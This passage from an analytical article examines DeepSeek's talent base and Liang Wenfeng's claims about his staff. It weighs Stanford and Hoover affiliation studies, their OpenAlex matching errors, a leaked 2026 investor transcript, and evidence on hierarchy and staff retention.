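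However, WIRED cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training DeepSeek's latest model took a tenth of the computing power used for Meta's Llama 3.1. Meta had more chips and used more, so the number of chips alone can't explain DeepSeek's result. But the estimate leaves out the experiments researchers run to learn how to train a model efficiently, which is where a large private cluster helps most. Wang Zihan told *MIT Technology Review* that the abundant computing and freedom he had at DeepSeek were "a luxury that few fresh graduates would get at any company". Pay helped too. Ma, citing the *Financial Times*, said it was comparable to ByteDance's, and Tan said it was higher. A manager who copied only the flat structure would lack the chips and salaries, which cost more to match.

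### A rebuke to Chinese industry

Sun thought Western coverage had missed Liang's real target, China's technology companies. In Sun's reading, Liang was telling them to throw away their playbooks or make room for bolder young people. Sun called trusting the young with important research "nothing short of revolutionary" in a country that values seniority and credentials. The interviews support much of this. In them, Liang complained that Chinese firms had spent thirty years making money and neglecting innovation.

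Tan extended the criticism to the state. Zhipu, a rival AI company, had government backing and money from Tencent and Alibaba, and recruited well-known veterans. DeepSeek had none of that support and, in Tan's account, used only local talent. Tan concluded that DeepSeek was an outlier, and that its success could not vindicate China's innovation system unless that system could produce more companies like it.

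WIRED, the BBC and the *New York Times* all consulted Marina Zhang, who studies Chinese innovation at the University of Technology Sydney, and she gave the strongest reply. She said that state scholarships, research grants and a national laboratory for deep learning had helped train thousands of specialists, and that the government had encouraged ties between universities and companies. DeepSeek took no state investment, but it hired from universities that the state had funded heavily. The authorities were also happy to associate themselves with DeepSeek. The Communist Party committee of Zhejiang province published a commentary urging others to "trust in young talent", and Liang had attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out. In the interviews, Liang blamed companies, investors and a lack of confidence, but not the government.

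### How far to discount the founder

In 2023, the Waves interviewer told Liang that some people thought a quantitative fund was talking up AI to draw attention to its other business. He answered that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. Lazarus, Tan and the *New York Times* later doubted his motives for a different reason. They connected his move into AI with the government's crackdown on speculative trading, whereas he had talked of curiosity. One of his business partners told the *Financial Times* that in the early days Liang "couldn't articulate his vision" beyond wanting to build something that would change the game.

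Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, was suspicious of R1's release. He told the BBC that its timing and messaging were what Beijing wanted, because they suggested that export controls did not work. He may be right about the release, but that is a poor reason to distrust Liang's interviews. In July 2024, when hardly anyone in Washington was paying attention to him, Liang told a Chinese business audience that the embargo on advanced chips was DeepSeek's main problem, which is close to the opposite message.

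But that audience gave Liang another motive, because it included people he might want to hire. Yang described Liang's line about solving the world's hardest problems as his pitch to recruits. An employer making such a pitch will naturally say that his staff care more about research than money, and DeepSeek's staff did not have to choose between the two. Liang's statement that V2's team had no returnees is easier to test, because DeepSeek named its researchers on its papers.

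## 2025 to 2026: researchers' records and Liang's remarks to investors

Amy Zegart, a senior fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, and Emerson Johnston, a master's student at Stanford, traced the careers of the people named. They published a first study in April 2025, with the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), and an update in June 2026. A month before the update, Liang talked about his staff again, this time to investors.

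### Two studies of DeepSeek's authors

For the first study, Zegart and Johnston searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five main papers up to R1. OpenAlex's author profiles list publications, citations and the institutions where each person has worked. They found profiles for 211 people, and 201 of these profiles listed at least one institution, so shares by country are out of 201.

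Of those 201 people, 111 (55 per cent) had only ever had Chinese affiliations. Forty-nine (24 per cent) had held an American one at some point, 31 of them for a single year. The Washington Times (2025) attributed DeepSeek's rise to homegrown researchers. The Decoder's *US think tank warns of "reverse brain drain" in China's AI sector* went further and called the company's research base "almost exclusively Chinese-educated". This presumably rests on the finding that 98 per cent had held some Chinese affiliation, which is unsurprising at a Chinese company and does not rule out a foreign education.

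Zegart and Johnston also concluded that the researchers were "not so green after all". The 31 people credited on all five papers, whom they called the Key Team, averaged 1,554 citations each, with a median of 501. The 265 people credited on OpenAI's report on its o1 model had a much higher average (4,403) but a median of only 338. Zegart and Johnston inferred that many of DeepSeek's central people had better academic records than their OpenAI counterparts. But this compares DeepSeek's 31 most regular authors with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for all of DeepSeek's authors was 249, lower than OpenAI's.

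The citations are also weaker evidence against Liang than they look. Zegart and Johnston collected them in February 2025, so they include citations of DeepSeek's own papers from 2024, and each of the 156 people credited on V2 gets full credit for that paper. The recruits Liang called inexperienced had little work experience, but they had published papers. He would consider someone who had just finished a doctorate at Peking University with several well-cited papers a novice, while Zegart and Johnston would count the same person as an established researcher.

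The update, which the Hoover Institution summarises, added the papers on V3.2 (December 2025) and V4 (April 2026).

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 | 80 |
| Average citations of those with a US affiliation | about 2,200 | 4,108 |
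| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |

The homegrown share barely changed. Citations rose greatly, which Johnston and Zegart attribute partly to how quickly the field adopted DeepSeek's 2025 work.

A bigger change is that the update has no affiliation for 85 of its 356 authors, compared with 22 of 223 in the first study. In 2025, the ten people who had a profile but no institution averaged fewer than five publications, and Zegart and Johnston took them to be junior. If the 85 are similar, the update leaves out many of the recent graduates Liang says he likes to hire. The share of all 356 authors with a purely Chinese career could be between 41 and 65 per cent, depending on where those 85 had been.

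Johnston and Zegart see two problems for the United States: its universities train researchers who then leave, and China now produces others who never come. In Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025), they had already urged the US government to compete harder for such researchers, because export controls and spending on computing could not by themselves preserve the country's lead.

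### The wrong Wenfeng Liang

OpenAlex uses software to match papers to authors, which is difficult with Chinese names. Different names in Chinese characters often have the same spelling in the Latin alphabet, and many people share the most common names. A wrong match adds another person's papers, citations and employers to a researcher's record.

This plainly happened in the first study. Zegart and Johnston list Liang himself among the authors who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, but he never studied overseas and has spent his career in China. The person who moved was almost certainly another Wenfeng Liang.

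The study has plenty of other warning signs. Its American institutions include Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer and a maker of fuel cells. Yang Dejian, a core contributor to R1's code-writing predecessor, supposedly worked at the British arm of Pharmaron, a drug research company. The study lists Wang Bingxuan and Wang Peiyi as having moved to the United States and stayed, although both worked on all five DeepSeek papers. Four authors are listed with no Chinese affiliation, although DeepSeek credits at least two of them as researchers or engineers. The median member of the Key Team has 51 publications, which is a lot for someone a few years out of university.

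Zegart and Johnston do not describe checking the profiles against CVs. Most of the errors probably make researchers look more international and more experienced than they are, because mixing a namesake's papers into a profile can only add countries and citations. Other errors have the opposite effect. The profiles miss a master's degree abroad if the student published nothing there, and the software can split one person's work between two profiles. On balance, the true homegrown share is probably higher than the studies report.

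The figures for the Key Team show how unstable the records are. In 2025, 14 of the 28 members with usable records had never had a foreign affiliation. The update puts the number at ten. Either several of these people took posts abroad within about a year, or, more likely, OpenAlex revised their profiles. The update also reports that a Key Team of 31 appears on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven must have been on the first five, so these would have to be the same 31 people. But *DeepSeek-V3.2* (Liu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) does not list Luo Fuli, one of the original members, as an author.

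Liang said in July 2024 that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas. Zegart and Johnston do not report the origins of V2's 156 contributors separately, and the update's main figures combine all seven papers. But the whole Key Team worked on V2, so if half of its members with usable records really had been abroad, Liang was wrong.

Eight of them had American affiliations. Some of these are believable, such as Zhu Qihao's at Carnegie Mellon and Shao Zhihong's at the University of Michigan, since both are natural places for a computer scientist to go. But a few months as a visiting student could produce the same record, and Liang may not have counted that. Guo Daya's affiliation with Microsoft Research in Britain may be a mistake for Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing. The studies give some reason to doubt that V2's team was as purely local as Liang made it sound, but they do not refute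 him. The CVs of the 105 people the V2 paper lists under research and engineering would settle the matter.

### The investor transcript

On 20 May 2026, while DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, Liang spent almost four hours talking to investors online. The host asked them not to share recordings. In July a 42-page text of the meeting spread through Chinese social media.

虎嗅's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”（全文）* (2026) reprinted the transcript of Liang's remarks with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced the text, an AI had tidied it up, and the speakers were not marked. The outlet had not heard the recording. A second version, *梁文锋四小时投资者交流会实录全文* ("full record of Liang Wenfeng's four-hour investor meeting"), adds the speakers' names and blanks out a competitor's name.

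DeepSeek has not confirmed either version, but according to Feng (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*, they gave the industry its clearest view yet of Liang's thinking. The best evidence that the text is genuine is a National Business Daily report, *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), in which institutions that had invested in DeepSeek said the meeting took place in May and the content was authentic. 姚 was more wary, pointing out that readers are slow to doubt a text that sounds like the Liang they know, and that his familiar manner is easy to imitate. The investors' word is probably enough to trust the substance, but not to rest an argument on a single word of the text, and several sentences are garbled.

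Besides saying his staff included "no wizards", Liang called himself and his colleagues "a group of very ordinary people". He said he preferred a story about ordinary people doing something extraordinary to one about geniuses. He described the group as more or less random and himself as only a graduate of a university that was not quite the best.

This is hard to take literally of a company that recruits at top universities. Liang also told the investors that DeepSeek had started with little money and few chips, but High-Flyer already owned about 10,000 A100s. 数字力场 (2026), in *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”*, compared his modesty to the Monkey King claiming to be clumsy with his fighting staff. Later in the meeting Liang said, more plausibly, that DeepSeek's advantage was in how it organised and motivated its people rather than in having cleverer ones, since clever people do not automatically work well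 together.

### Who leaves China, and what they lack

Liang told the investors that there was almost no gap in people between China and the United States, because they were largely the same people. Some Chinese researchers go abroad and others stay, and he said it was fairly random which. The clever ones were not the ones who left. (One garbled sentence seems to put slightly more than half of the very cleverest abroad.)

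The Hoover figures appear to contradict him, since researchers with an American affiliation are the most cited group. But older researchers have had more time both to travel and to collect citations. Wrong matches add to the problem, because a profile that includes a namesake's papers tends to gain both foreign affiliations and citations. "Random" is still too strong, because American doctoral programmes select their students carefully and families need money or a scholarship to send them. Liang's narrower claim, that many of the most able stay, is much easier to believe, and it is the one his hiring depends on.

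He then said that Chinese AI talent was, on the whole, behind American talent after all. He attributed the gap to computing power, since Chinese researchers have fewer chips, so they can run fewer experiments and their training suffers. The two statements are compatible if the first is about ability and the second about what people have had the chance to learn. But this is a clear shift from 2023, when he played down experience. By 2026 he was saying that Chinese researchers were behind because they lacked experience running large numbers of experiments.

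Liang said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. That is less than half of the 50,000 or more that Dylan Patel had guessed in early 2025. Liang also said that the largest American models used about 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese ones used tens of billions, and that DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent 50 billion yuan.

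If he is right, American export controls limit the size of Chinese models and also slow the training of Chinese researchers, which would make the controls more effective than Zegart and Johnston suggest. But Liang was speaking to investors whose money he intended to spend on chips, so he had a strong reason to describe chips as the one thing DeepSeek lacked. He said he would be delighted to use up all the money within six months.

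Liang was relaxed about the supply of staff. He said that every young industry is short of people at first, and recalled that China once had too few web developers and airline pilots. Companies train new people quickly, he said, and such shortages pass in two or three years. He had been less confident in 2024, when he hoped that China could perhaps train its own top talent.

### Some departments now need hierarchy

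In July 2024 Liang described a company without ranks or departments. In the transcript he says that staff choose their own research and nobody gives them targets, but that the company also assigns what he calls "proper business" (正事), such as the work needed to release V4. He wanted assigned work to take up no more than half of anyone's time.

It is unclear how far this holds in practice. Liang also said that about half of the core researchers were labelling data, which means preparing the examples a model learns from. He explained that progress at this stage depended on high-quality labelling, which was too expensive to buy in quantity. The work is important, but most of them probably would not have chosen it out of curiosity.

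When an investor asked how DeepSeek would be organised in future, Liang said that some departments would need a fairly strict hierarchy, while others could stay loose and flat. He said he was already making the change because many things could not move forward without it. In June, *'Humanity now stands on the eve of AGI'* (Hale, 2026) reported that DeepSeek wanted to "at least double the size of every department". By October it was expanding its team rapidly, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly ramps up hiring as it maps out new growth plans* (2026).

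The new hierarchy does not seem to have reached research. In November, *DeepSeek无人创业* (2026), by the Chinese investment news outlet PEdaily, still described the research team as having roughly two levels, Liang and everyone else. Engineering is changing faster. In May, Chow (2026) reported in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* that the company had hired an engineer from Jane Street, an American trading firm, for a new team building the software that turns a model into an agent that can act on its own. The recruit was apparently Cui Tianyi, whom Tao described by September as the team's head. An outsider with years of experience had taken charge of an important team within months. Liang never ruled this out, but it is very different from giving the core jobs to new graduates.

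数字力场 doubted that the rest of the culture would survive growth. An organisation that runs on a shared vision, with no targets and little overtime, may suit a hundred people, but at a thousand it will have many managers and product staff who did not join for the research. Liang did not explain how he would deal with this.

### The interest he cannot give up

Liang told the investors that he would give way on almost anything, including profit, users and market share, but not on keeping the team stable. He called this DeepSeek's greatest interest and perhaps its only one. He said that if nobody left, the company would certainly achieve artificial general intelligence sooner or later. He described losing the team, which he had called DeepSeek's moat in 2024, as the biggest risk.

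He said the funding round had greatly reduced the risk of staff leaving because they had received many stock options, which give them a share in any rise in the company's value. In 2024 he had said that many of his staff cared far more about doing research than about money. He still believed that most were not there just for the money, and argued that if the oldest and most important employees stayed, the others would too, even with fewer options. But he acknowledged that other temptations had appeared once the sums grew very large. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, relayed a Chinese report that Guo Daya's new package could average 100 million yuan (14.7 million dollars) a year, depending on the value of his options.

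Liang also claimed that DeepSeek had always had low turnover compared with its rivals. Readers can test this against DeepSeek's papers, which put a star next to contributors who have since left. KrASIA's *DeepSeek V4 report lists ten departures* counted ten former employees among nearly 300 contributors in April 2026. That count leaves out anyone who left too early to work on V4.

Comparing successive lists is a better test. In December 2024, *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) listed 56 researchers and engineers without a star whose given names began with letters from A to R. A year later, the V3.2 paper listed 55 of them, three with a star. At least 52 of the 56, or 93 per cent, were therefore still at DeepSeek, which is very good retention for a company in this field, especially after a year in which it became famous and rivals had reason to recruit its staff.

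The losses were heavier at the top. PEdaily names four researchers who had joined other companies by April 2026:

- Luo Fuli went to Xiaomi in November 2025 to run its AI laboratory, though she already had a star in the V3 paper eleven months earlier.
- Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent at the end of 2025.
- Ruan Chong became chief scientist of DeepRoute.ai, a self-driving company, in January 2026.
- Guo Daya joined ByteDance in April 2026 as one of the leaders of its work on agents.

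All four belonged to the original Key Team, so DeepSeek had lost at least four of its 31 most consistent authors, or 13 per cent. Guo was also one of the 18 core contributors to R1, and he left about a month before Liang spoke to the investors. Liang's claim about turnover was fair for the staff as a whole, but he most needed to keep people like these four.

The comparison with rivals is harder to check. *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that nearly 70 technical specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building team, within a year, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. DeepSeek lost far fewer, but ByteDance employs far more AI researchers, and the article does not give the size of Seed.

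PEdaily reported in November that news of departures had become rare since the first funding round, and that hardly anyone had left DeepSeek to found a company. It attributed this to the options, which are worth a lot at a company valued at more than 500 billion yuan with only a few hundred employees. It also noted that DeepSeek's many new investors had no reason to poach its staff. But not every departure makes the news, as the V3.2 paper also marks Li Junlong and Huang Kexin as having left, and neither is among the four people PEdaily names.
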